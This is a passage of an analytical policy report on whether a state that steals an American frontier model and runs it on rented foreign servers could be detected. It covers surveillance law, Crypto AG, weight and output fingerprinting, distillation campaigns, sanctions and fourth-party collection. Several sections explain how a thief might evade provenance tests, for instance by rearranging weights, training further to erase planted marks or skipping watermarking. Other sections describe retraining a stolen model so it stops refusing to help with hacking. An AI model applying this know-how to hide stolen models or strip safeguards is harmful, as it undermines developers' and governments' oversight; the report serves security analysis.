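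Section 702's geographic reach is also unclear. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a way of collecting from communications systems inside the United States. If an American cloud company ran the thief's servers in Malaysia, a Section 702 directive might still cover traffic that passed through the United States or data that the company's American staff could retrieve, though this is an inference from how cloud companies work. The treatment of subsidiaries is unclear too. The U.S. Code's *§ 1885. Definitions*, from the part of FISA that protects cooperating companies against lawsuits, expressly includes parents and subsidiaries, but the Congressional Research Service's list of companies that can receive a directive does not mention them.

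Section 702 may be useful even against an operator with no American connection. The sales manager of a Malaysian data center, for example, is a foreigner abroad, so if he uses an American email service, the agencies could collect his messages as long as they expected to find foreign intelligence in them. His contracts and invoices might show which data centers to search, though they would not contain the model.

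### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whatever country they store it in. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court had before it a case in which Microsoft had refused to give American investigators emails from a server in Ireland.

If the thief rented a server in Malaysia from an American company, the FBI could get a warrant from an American judge by showing probable cause that the server held evidence of a crime, then serve it on the company in the United States. The FBI would not have to wait months for mutual legal assistance or tell Malaysian officials that an American developer had lost a model. The judge could also forbid the company from telling its customer about the warrant. It would not matter whether running a stolen model was a crime in Malaysia, because hacking a Californian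 company and stealing its trade secrets for a foreign government are crimes under American law.

The CLOUD Act's main limitation is that it serves criminal investigations. The FBI needs evidence about a particular account, so it cannot search a cloud company's customers in the hope of finding a stolen model. The company has to hand over only the data it holds, and the act does not require it to break its customer's encryption. If handing over the data would break the host state's law, the company can ask the American court to consider that, which might at least cause delay.

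A warrant also gets the government a copy of the data but doesn't stop the model from running. This limitation may matter less than it seems, because an American company would probably not wait for an order to cut off a customer it learned was running a stolen American model.

The act also covers some foreign operators, because it applies to any company over which American courts have jurisdiction. A Singaporean firm with an office in California and many American customers might have to obey a warrant, while one that did business only in Asia probably would not. Buying American chips should not by itself bring an operator under the act, although it gives Washington other ways to pressure the company.

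### Spying abroad under Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, is the main authority for American spying outside the United States. Intelligence agencies do not need a court's approval to spy on foreigners abroad under the order, and it makes little difference who owns the server. But the order does not require anyone to help them, so they have to tap a cable, hack the machine, recruit an employee or find a company willing to cooperate.

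Intelligence agencies have secretly tapped companies' networks even where they could have made the companies cooperate. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a program called MUSCULAR, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart copied data from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers outside the United States. The NSA could already demand data from both companies under Section 702, but the taps gave it access to far more, without the companies' knowledge. Both companies responded by encrypting more of the traffic between their data centers.

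A thief would presumably encrypt its connection to the server. A tap on the cable would show that someone was using the server, but not what the questions or answers were. To read those, the agency would generally have to get into the server or the computer at the other end. American agencies are good at this, but they have many other targets, and they would first need a reason to choose this server out of the many in the region.

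The lapse of Section 702 may lead the government to rely more on this route. The Congressional Research Service reports that in June 2026 the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to identify the targets it might lose, find other ways to collect on them, and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order probably could not make companies cooperate as a statute does, but a thief could not safely assume that the lapse had ended American surveillance.

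An agency might be allowed to read a server for months without having permission to change anything on it. If the United States wiped the server to shut the model down while hiding its own role, that could count as covert action, which the president must approve in writing and report to Congress.

### Partner services and the case of Crypto AG

An intelligence service in the host state can physically enter the building that houses the servers. It may also be able to use the host government's legal orders, or it can ask a local operator for a favour. Little is publicly known about how closely the services of Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states work with American agencies. The most informative public example comes from Switzerland, and it also shows how badly governments can misjudge a foreign supplier.

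Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made machines governments used to encrypt their messages. In *The intelligence coup of the century*, Miller (2020) drew on internal CIA and German histories to show that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly controlled the company from 1970. They rigged the machines so they could easily break the codes. The Germans left in the early 1990s because they thought the risk of discovery had grown too great, but the CIA carried on until 2018.

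More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's equipment, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships. The Americans read the messages of Iran's leaders during the 1979 hostage crisis and passed intelligence about Argentina's military to Britain during the Falklands War. In 1986, they intercepted messages in which Libyan officials congratulated themselves on the bombing of a Berlin disco. At times, including in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

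The customers had some warning. Documents released in the 1970s showed that the company's founder had corresponded with an NSA pioneer, and officials including President Reagan made careless remarks. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who did not know the machines were rigged, and the arrest drew heavy publicity. The company still stayed in business for another 25 years.

The Swiss intelligence service eventually joined in. According to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, the service began to obtain reliable information about the company in autumn 1993 and learned that foreign agencies owned it and that it exported weak machines. It then collected technical details and customer lists to break the codes too. Later it secured this access with the Americans' agreement.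 The committee found that Swiss law allowed the service to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign agency to spy on other countries, and still did in 2020.

Hardly anyone else in the Swiss government knew. The federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but failed to find out who owned it, and the intelligence service did not share what it knew. The defence minister in office in 2020 was the first to learn of the operation. A thief that chose a host country for its friendly ministers or its neutrality could make the same mistake as Crypto's customers. The committee observed that Swiss companies benefit abroad from their country's neutral image, which makes them attractive cover for foreign spies.

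The Swiss service got something in return for its cooperation, and a partner that helped find a stolen AI model might want a copy of it. The United States would have to weigh the risk of trusting the partner with the model against the risk of leaving the thief alone. For a small task, such as finding out who rented a particular server rack, the United States could ask for help without explaining why.

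Crypto AG is strong evidence that a foreign supplier can badly expose governments. It is also evidence against deterrence, because most of them underestimated the risk and kept using the machines. The case is only a loose parallel to rented servers. By controlling one manufacturer, the CIA could weaken the machines of all that company's customers at once, whereas a thief can choose among many companies that rent out AI chips. Nobody has shown that an intelligence service secretly owns one of them. The method is not obsolete, though. Until 2021, the FBI secretly ran Anom, a company that supplied encrypted phones to criminals, and read their messages.

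### Which operators the United States can reach

Suppose the server is in a third country and the United States already has some reason to suspect it.

| Operator | Section 702, until March 2027 | CLOUD Act | Executive Order 12333 | Partner service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned company | Probably applies to data within reach of its American staff; unclear for data kept only abroad | Applies to data the company controls | Applies, but is often unnecessary | Applies |
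| Local company | Cannot normally compel it; may reach its staff's accounts with American providers | Does not apply unless American courts have jurisdiction over the company | Applies | Applies, and is probably the best route |
| Company owned by the thief's own nationals | Same as for a local company | Same as for a local company, but the company is more likely to defy an order | Applies, but with little hope of willing help from inside | Applies if the host is prepared to upset the thief state |

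The entries on Section 702 are inferences from published descriptions of the law, which do not discuss stolen models. The table also assumes the operator controls the machines. If the thief brings its own servers into an American company's building, the company may have no data to hand over under the CLOUD Act.

A company owned by the thief's nationals still depends on local people and businesses, even though its staff are the least likely to help the United States. It may rent its building from a local landlord, and it needs electricity, network connections and repairs. A partner service could approach any of these suppliers without the company finding out.

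### Leaving the market open as a window

Tan suggests that the United States may have had a strategic reason for its long failure to restrict foreign rivals from renting chips through the cloud. An open market would give the government insight into the activities of Chinese technology companies, preserve sales for American firms, and keep a restriction available for Washington to impose later. He writes that whether the intelligence outweighs the harm to security from letting Chinese developers use the chips "remains an open question", and that Congress should consider it before closing the market.

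The legal power Tan cites is FISA's power over American cloud providers, but by his own account most of the known Chinese renting takes place in third countries, where many operators are local. Access is therefore probably most limited there. Tan also wrote before Section 702 lapsed, so access could become more limited in March 2027.

The United States may also have left the market open for simpler reasons. Industry groups opposed the bill to restrict it, and the Trump administration wanted to sell more American technology abroad. The remote access rule of November 2026 suggests that the government now cares more about restricting Chinese access than about watching it, although a licensing system would also help identify the customers.

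The value of access is easier to see when a server holds a stolen model. The United States might discover a theft that the victim had not noticed by looking at such a server once, whereas watching a lawful Chinese developer might show it a little about the developer's progress. This would give the United States a reason to keep its access secret rather than reveal it to scare thieves away.

Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that openly checking on customers has the opposite effect, because stricter checks raise a country's counterintelligence concerns and can motivate it to rely on its own computing power. This is close to the deterrence argument, but it concerns lawful customers. They base it on their own judgement and discussions with a group of experts, and offer no data on companies that moved their work home for this reason.

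### The careful thief

A careful thief of an American model would avoid every operator that the United States can compel, including American companies wherever their servers are and foreign companies that do a lot of business in the United States. The CLOUD Act would then be of little use against the thief, and Section 702 could provide only indirect clues. The United States would have to rely on spying from outside or on a partner intelligence service.

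The major powers behaved this way with Crypto AG. Miller reports that the Soviet Union and China never bought its machines because they suspected, correctly, that it had ties to the West. Avoiding the machines protected them from direct exposure, but the CIA's history suggests that the Americans still learned a lot about both by reading other countries' messages about their dealings with Moscow and Beijing. A less careful operator or supplier could likewise expose a careful thief.

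Some invented numbers show how much this caution might achieve. Suppose the United States has a 60 percent chance of reaching a server through an American operator's legal obligations, a 20 percent chance through hacking, and a 20 percent chance through a partner service. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 74 percent.

A thief who avoids American operators removes the first route and lowers the chance of access to 36 percent. If the chance of recognising the model is two fifths, the illustrative figure used earlier, the loss from discovery must be about seven times the gain from renting to deter the thief, instead of a little over three times. Careful thieves are therefore harder to deter from renting in general, though they are easily deterred from using an American company.

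But this calculation assumes that the thief can tell who its operator is. The Swiss police could not establish who owned a company in their own country, so a foreign government may struggle to find out who controls a cloud company in Malaysia. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation concluded that the Swiss government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because the authorities can properly check a product only if the supplier develops and makes it in Switzerland. A state that rents servers abroad can't impose a similar requirement.

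The surest way around this problem is to use a company owned by the thief's own nationals, but such companies attract attention. American officials were already investigating Megaspeed over its chips and its Chinese customers. An agency looking for a model stolen by China would sensibly start with companies like that, and might never look at a small customer of an American cloud company. The thief could try to hide among those small customers, and Tang and Tran cite reports that users linked to China have already hidden their identities by renting through intermediaries. But the thief would then rely on the United States never learning which account to ask about, since a single warrant could expose the thief.

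China has its own cloud companies that operate abroad. A state without such companies would have to run the stolen model at home or trust a foreign company whose real owners it might not know.

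## Whether anyone would recognise the stolen model

To fully expose the thief state, an outsider who gets into a rented server would have to establish that the server runs a large AI model, that this is the stolen model, and that a particular state is behind it. Billing and power records may be enough to show that a large model is running. Identifying the model requires a copy of its weights or a good sample of its answers, and even a perfect identification may not show who rented the machines.

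### What an operator sees

Cloud companies know much less about their customers' work than about the customers themselves. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how these companies could help regulate AI, they collect names, billing addresses, payment details and the internet addresses from which people log in. They also record which chips each customer rents and for how long, how much power the machines draw, and how much data passes between them. They do not normally keep or inspect the customer's code and data, which would include a thief's stolen weights and the questions the thief asks the model.

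A provider could probably tell from these records that a customer was running a model on a large scale, but not which model. In laboratory tests, programs trained on technical data from the machines distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. The paper cautions that real data centers vary more than the tests did, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. A provider that checked 1,000 customers would get about 50 wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that nobody has systematically tested such programs against customers who disguise their work.

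Even a perfect program would not narrow the search much, because many of the big customers in a data center built for AI are probably running large models, and nearly all of them have a right to do so.

Operators could look more closely than they generally say they do, as Tan points out, and a thief cannot check whether they keep their word. But an operator needs a reason to look. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had searched its own financial records, documents and emails without opening the customer's files. It found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and disabled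 some of those services.

Microsoft already had these records when the story came out. They were good enough to confirm a suspicion, but journalists had to raise it first. Smith thanked the journalists for information that Microsoft's privacy commitments had kept it from getting. Microsoft also knew that its customer was a defence ministry. A thief that rented servers through a front company would give the server operator even less reason to check.

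### Identifying a model from its weights

Model fingerprinting means identifying a model by traces it carries, which may be accidental results of training or marks the developer planted. A developer that obtains a suspect model's weights can compare them with its own to look for accidental traces.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on the random numbers developers put into a model before training it. Each layer of the model contains thousands of small calculating units, and the random numbers influence which unit develops which function. If two models started with different random numbers, similar units should be in the same positions only by chance. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether their positions match. If the first unit pairs with the first, the second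 with the second and so on, the models almost certainly share an origin.

The researchers compared 21 public models, which made 210 pairs. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. It gives a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least that well by chance. For related pairs, this was often too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One model still matched after training on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. The test also confirmed that the Mistral model that leaked in early 2024 was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

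A thief could defeat this version by rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that allows for such changes. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but it behaved as it should on 141 unrelated pairs of models, and it still recognised a model after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Some other methods are more fragile. One method compared in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found almost no similarity between a model and a copy that had been pruned, or made smaller by cutting parts out.

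The test counts a distilled model as unrelated to the original, because a distilled model starts from its own random weights. If a company caught with a suspiciously similar model claimed that it had only trained on the original's answers, the victim could use a match between the weights to disprove this.

These experiments used open models much smaller than the best closed ones. The principle does not depend on size, so the test should also work on a frontier model, though this is an inference.

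### Identifying a model from its answers

A developer without access to the suspect model's weights can still test whether it came from their training run, because models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. The developer takes passages from its training data, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether later passages tend to score higher. Developers normally shuffle their data, so a model with no connection to that training run should show no such pattern.

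The researchers tried this on more than 40 modified versions of open models. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million. They used 100,000 tokens of queries for one family of models and 5 million for another, and both amounts would be feasible for an agency. Three of the models that gave weak results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a thief that escaped the test this way would have damaged the stolen model.

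This version requires someone to give the model chosen passages. An agency that only intercepts traffic is limited to whatever the thief's staff asked. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for this harder case. One counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, and needed at least several hundred thousand tokens. In the other, the developer repeats the last part of training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained copies.

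Retraining worked with far less text, but not reliably. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was about 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher. In experiments with tiny models, the method also lost its power once the thief had trained the model further on about 1 percent of the number of documents used in the original training. At the reported price of Gemini Ultra, repeating 1 percent of the training would cost nearly $2 million per copy, which would not stop a government.

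Relying on resemblance alone is riskier. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compared the words that models were internally inclined to produce. Models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 for similarity, higher than the 0.39 for models that shared a parent. Developers that train on much of the same public text could therefore produce unrelated models that look related.

Distillation causes a similar problem. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), a model scored 0.31 on a fingerprint test before it had any contact with another developer's model, and 0.88 after training on that model's answers. The researchers count this as a success, because it lets a developer catch distillers. But it also makes weight theft harder to prove, because matching answers could instead come from distillation, which is innocent or at least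 less serious. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test does not formally rule out distillation either, because a model trained on the original's answers is not independent of the original's training.

This objection is much weaker if the developer never released the stolen model. Outsiders could not have distilled a model they had no access to, so even matching answers would point to a theft of some kind. The most valuable models to steal may therefore be the easiest to recognise.

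### Marks planted in advance

A developer can also prepare for theft by training its model to give odd answers to a few secret questions. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests one such scheme, Chain & Hash. The researchers chose ten private questions and assigned each an answer from a list of 256. They put each question to the suspect model once and counted two correct answers as proof that the model was marked. An unrelated model that picked answers from the list at random would pass about once in 1,500 tries. Real unrelated models would rarely produce any of the planted answers, so false alarms should be rarer still.

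The marks may not last. In *KinGuard* (2026), modest further training on public datasets erased Chain & Hash entirely, and *EverTracer* (2025) reports detection rates close to zero for a similar scheme. Both papers propose sturdier marks, so the researchers have an interest in showing that the older ones fail. Some newer marks depend on the meaning of many answers instead of exact phrases. One of these, in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), kept at least 96 percent of its information when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the model's general instructions. A thief would probably train a stolen model further anyway, for instance to stop it refusing to help with hacking, so a developer could not safely rely on a planted mark alone.

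Watermarks are even less useful against this kind of thief. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text. The developer's software usually creates it by slightly changing the choice of words as the model generates text, and a thief that runs the weights with its own software can skip that step.

### Intercepted answers and a copy of memory

Suppose an American agency intercepts a few thousand words of answers from a rented server in Malaysia and suspects that the model came from a developer in California. The developer tests the text and gets a p-value of one in a thousand. If an informant had already pointed to this server, the result would strongly support the suspicion. But if the agency had collected text from 1,000 servers in the hope of finding something, it should expect about one match this good by chance. If the model was sold to the public, the text might also have come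 from a distilled copy.

The agency then obtains a copy of the server's memory, which holds the weights. The developer may need only part of them, because Zhu and colleagues could match individual layers. A match would leave practically no doubt that the server was running the developer's model or something built from it, and the developer would know whether it had allowed anyone to run a copy there. But the match would not prove that the people using the server stole the model. They could have bought it from the thief or received it from an ally.

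The intercepted text might be better evidence of who was using the model. If they were asking it to translate a neighbouring country's military messages, the agency could probably guess which government they worked for without identifying the model.

Encryption reduces what an outsider can get in either case. Some chips can also keep data encrypted in memory during use, which can prevent even the operator from reading it.

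### From a rented account to a state

The name on the rental contract may belong to a shell company, and Tan notes that virtual private networks can hide users' locations. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that customers can fake much of what they tell a provider about themselves but can hardly alter the record of which chips they used and when.

Disguises like these can fail even when people put a lot of effort into them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other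 companies had seen. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers.

Anthropic could study 16 million exchanges because the requests came to its own service. A company that rents out chips would normally see only that its customer was sending and receiving data. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to companies and did not claim that the Chinese government had ordered them. An agency would need other evidence, such as the front company's funding or its staff's messages, to show that a state was behind a stolen model. It might already have this evidence if it had found the server by following a known intelligence officer.

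The remote access rule gives operators a new reason to ask who their customers are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters as well as on the customer itself. It applies above the computing power of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. This should make simple front companies riskier for a Chinese thief. It would do little against a front whose real owner appears in no company register, or against a thief from a country the rule does not cover.

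### The victim has to know

Tests that compare weights need both the original and the suspect copy, and normally only the developer has the original. The host state's police could seize a complete set of weights and still be unable to identify them without the developer's help. The developer would have little reason to offer help if it did not know about the theft.

The arguments over DeepSeek in early 2025 show how little outsiders can establish on their own. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) judged it likely that the company had distilled a stronger model, but found no way to determine whether it had stolen weights. The note called theft unlikely because there were no secondary signs of it, and said that only the victim would be likely to notice a theft. Outsiders could examine DeepSeek's weights, which the company had published, but could not compare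 them with those of American developers that keep theirs secret. If a stolen model were running on a rented server, outsiders would start without access to either set of weights.

The earlier illustration put *q*, the chance of recognising and tracing the model, at two fifths. That would be about right if the outsider had a 95 percent chance of telling that a large model was running, then a 70 percent chance of identifying it, and then a 60 percent chance of tracing it to the state. These invented figures assume that the victim knows about the theft. If there is only an even chance that the victim knows, and nobody would identify the model otherwise, *q* falls to one fifth. With *p* still at one half, the loss needed to deter the thief would rise from five times the gain from renting to ten times.

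However, the thief may not know whether the victim has noticed the theft. If it assumes the victim has, it will be just as cautious even if it is wrong. It has much less reason to fear a foreign server if it is confident that it left no trace.

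## What the thief would lose if found out or robbed

In the deterrence argument, *L* is the thief's loss if an outsider reaches the server and recognises the model. It covers several losses, which different outsiders can cause. The victim state might learn of the theft and close the route the thief used. The host's police might cut the power without knowing what was running, and a rival intelligence service might take a copy and leave everything else in place.

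| What the thief could lose | Who could cause the loss | Must they recognise the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The secret of the theft, and the access that made it possible | The victim state, or anyone who informs it | Yes |
| The privacy of its questions, the answers and any training it has added | Anyone who can read the server | No |
| The rented machines | The host state or the operator | No |
| Trade and diplomatic relations | The victim state and its allies | Yes, and they must trace it to the thief |
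| Sole possession of the copy | Other states' spies, the host or criminals | No |

### The secret and the way in

A developer that learns someone else has its model will want to know how the thief got it. Developers save many versions of a model during training, so comparing the thief's file with those versions should show roughly when the thief took it and which machines held it at the time. The developer could then dismiss an insider, fix a software flaw or replace stolen passwords.

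Lasting access to the developer's network may be worth more to the thief than the stolen file. A stolen model soon loses most of its lead over free ones, but a thief who keeps that access can take the next model too. A thief who bought the file from an employee who has since left has no such access, and so would lose much less if found out.

Secrecy also protects what the thief does with the model. Suppose the thief uses it to find unknown flaws in American software. Once the developer learns of the theft, it can use the same model to search the same software and warn the companies that make it. The two searches would probably find many of the same flaws.

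The thief could lose all this without renting a server, because the developer might find traces of the theft in its own network records or a defector might reveal it. So only the extra risk from running the model abroad counts against renting. If the developer has already worked out who took the model, the thief has little secrecy left to lose, and finding the foreign server would reveal only where one copy is.

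### Questions, answers and added training

If the thief's staff ask the model to look for weaknesses in a neighbour's power grid, an outsider who can read their queries can warn the neighbour. How much leaks depends mainly on how long the outsider has access. A police raid captures what is on the machines that day, while an intelligence service that goes unnoticed for six months can read everything the staff asked in that time.

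An outsider that controls the server could also change the model's answers. For example, it might make the model leave flaws in the programs it writes, which the thief would then install on its own computers.

The thief would face the same risks running a free model on foreign servers, so they are a reason to avoid those servers but not to avoid stealing. The thief can also limit the damage by sending only its less sensitive questions abroad.

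Data used for further training is harder to keep separate from the model. A state might train its stolen copy on thousands of secret reports so that it could analyse new ones, and the weights would absorb some of the reports' contents. Models memorise data from the end of training slightly better than the rest, and the thief's data would come last. Someone who copied the adapted model could query it for as long as they liked and might recover fragments of the reports.

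The weights can also reveal the thief's technical improvements. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods its makers used to create or improve it. The paper is about developers, but a thief that had found a way to make the model faster or more capable would risk revealing its methods in the same way.

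### Why seizure leaves the thief with the model

A thief still has a stolen model after the police seize a server with the model on it, because the thief can keep another copy at home. A chip smuggler, by contrast, loses the chips that customs officers seize. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe weights as discrete digital artefacts, which a developer can isolate in a way it can't isolate its researchers' know-how. This makes weights easier to guard before a theft. But afterwards the thief can make as many copies as it likes, and no court can check that it has deleted them all.

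If the servers are seized, the thief loses the use of them and probably its secrecy. The money at stake is small for a state. Renting one Nvidia B300 chip cost about $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, a thief that had paid a month's rent in advance on 1,000 chips would lose at most about $5.2 million. It would lose more if it owned the servers, since it would have to replace them.

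How much the thief loses if its servers are seized depends mostly on whether it can find other machines. Suppose a stolen model keeps its lead for ten months, running it on rented servers is worth 7 units a month to the thief, and the police seize the servers after four months. If the thief takes a month to rent from someone else, it loses 7 units. If nobody will rent to it again, it loses the remaining six months of use, worth 42 units. Seizure is therefore a weak threat while plenty of operators ask few questions, but it becomes much more serious if chips are scarce or governments share information about suspicious customers.

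The Chinese developer Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expected this interval to stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, The Business Times reports. A state that only wanted to run a stolen model would need fewer chips than Moonshot, which also trains new models, and losing one data center would be much less serious than losing all foreign capacity. Still, even a company based in China, with access to the chips there, would probably struggle to replace the computing it rents abroad.

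Seizing the server also warns the thief. If the victim state had been secretly reading the server, a raid would end its access and might prompt the thief to move other copies of the model somewhere safer. An intelligence service might therefore oppose a raid that the police wanted. Seizure makes most sense when stopping the thief from using the model matters more than monitoring the server, for example when the thief is about to use the model in a cyberattack.

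### The distillation campaigns and what followed

No government has publicly punished another for stealing a frontier model's weights, so the likely penalties are hard to estimate. The closest recent case involves distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker accusation than saying that Beijing ordered the copying.

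A distiller can query an American model through the developer's own service, a cloud company, or middlemen known as transfer stations, which get around the developers' ban on customers in China. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes ways to use the model besides training on its answers. The distiller can trick the model into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, have it clean up training data, or have it grade the new model's attempts at difficult problems.

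CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. By another estimate, DeepSeek used only about 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train its R1 model.

A distiller has to pay for the chips to train its own model, which will copy some of the original's abilities better than others. The developer can interrupt the copying, and the distiller must start again when the developer releases something better. A thief with the weights has an exact copy that needs no further training, and nothing the developer does later can make it worse. Stealing weights would also normally require hacking a network or recruiting an insider, whereas the agencies accuse the six companies of breaking the developers' terms of use.

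The agencies' three immediate recommendations were that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the copying less useful. A developer that discovered a weight thief inside its network could similarly leave a doctored model for it to steal. A thief that feared this would have to test everything it took.

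By early December 2026, no sanctions on any of the six companies for distillation appear to have followed. Several other measures look like penalties but do not fit:

- A ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies became public on 19 October, but the order dates from late July, before the agencies named the companies, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.
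- The November blacklisting of Megaspeed also covered six other Southeast Asian companies. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, which was a risk of chip diversion. One of them is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), but the listing had nothing to do with copying models.
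- The remote access rule took effect on 19 November and could hurt all six. But it applies whether or not a company has distilled anything, so none of them can avoid it by behaving well.

Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the blacklist, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Congress may still require tougher action. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish distillers, according to CNAS.

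The developers' own defences have had a clearer effect. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Those safeguards would not slow a thief that already has the weights.

### Penalties for stealing trade secrets

The United States has punished theft in the ordinary sense more directly. In February 2026, it sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker that dealt in hacking tools stolen from an American company. This was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The State Department also sanctioned an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates.

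On 19 October 2026, the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury had convicted Ding in January of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures.

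Stealing weights resembles these cases more than distillation does, so a thief should expect a stronger response than the six companies have faced. But the penalties did not come until more than two years after prosecutors charged Ding, and they fell on companies and individuals. A state that sent its own officers to steal a model could ignore sanctions on a front company. The United States might do far more if it considered the model vital to its security, although its caution over DeepSeek suggests that a thief able to retaliate would have some protection.

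Sanctions may frighten the operator more than the thief, because the operator would have more to lose. The action against the company in the Emirates shows that Washington will punish affiliates in third countries. A data center company that knowingly ran a stolen model could lose access to American chips and banks. That threat might make operators turn away suspicious customers, which would leave the thief fewer servers to choose from even if it did not fear sanctions itself.

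### Fourth-party collection

Intelligence services often steal from one another's hackers, a practice known as fourth-party collection. *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017), by two researchers at the security company Kaspersky Lab, explains how it works. Typically, hackers break into a victim's computer, send the stolen files to a server, often a rented one, and collect them from there. Another agency can intercept the files on the way, which leaves almost no trace. It may learn much more by breaking into the server, where it can copy the hackers' tools, record everything they do, and plant code in the stolen files that tracks them to the hackers' own computers.

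Guerrero-Saade and Raiu argue that spies are often no better at protecting their own servers than their victims are. Hackers who hide among the ordinary customers of reputable hosting companies are especially exposed, because a powerful agency may already have access through the host. A thief that hid a stolen model among a cloud company's small customers could be exposed in the same way. Even the strongest agencies have limited resources and usually pass over targets that would require expensive new tools. But the researchers make an exception for critical targets, and a stolen frontier model would probably be one.

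The best-documented cases involve Turla, a hacking group that the US government attributes to Russia's Federal Security Service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* dates Turla's use of an Iranian group's tools and servers to 2017. According to an advisory that the NSA (2019) wrote with its British partners, Turla copied files and records of the Iranians' keystrokes. It also obtained lists of their current victims, passwords to their servers, and the code it needed to build its own versions of one of their tools. The people behind the tools were "almost certainly not aware" of this.

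A later case is closer to a stolen model on a rented server. From November 2022, Turla broke into servers belonging to a group of spies based in Pakistan, according to Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024), which calls Turla Secret Blizzard. Some were virtual private servers, a common kind of rented machine, where the group kept stolen files. In Afghanistan, Turla generally used the group's access to get into government computers. In India, it mostly left the victims' computers alone and put its software on the group's servers, including those that held files from Indian military and defence institutions. Turla could therefore take the stolen files without breaking into the institutions they came from.

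Microsoft estimates that Turla, a Russian group, used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years, and calls the practice unusual but not unique. Nearly all the detail in these cases concerns Turla, perhaps because security companies were watching it closely. The cases therefore show that re-theft is possible, but not how often it happens.

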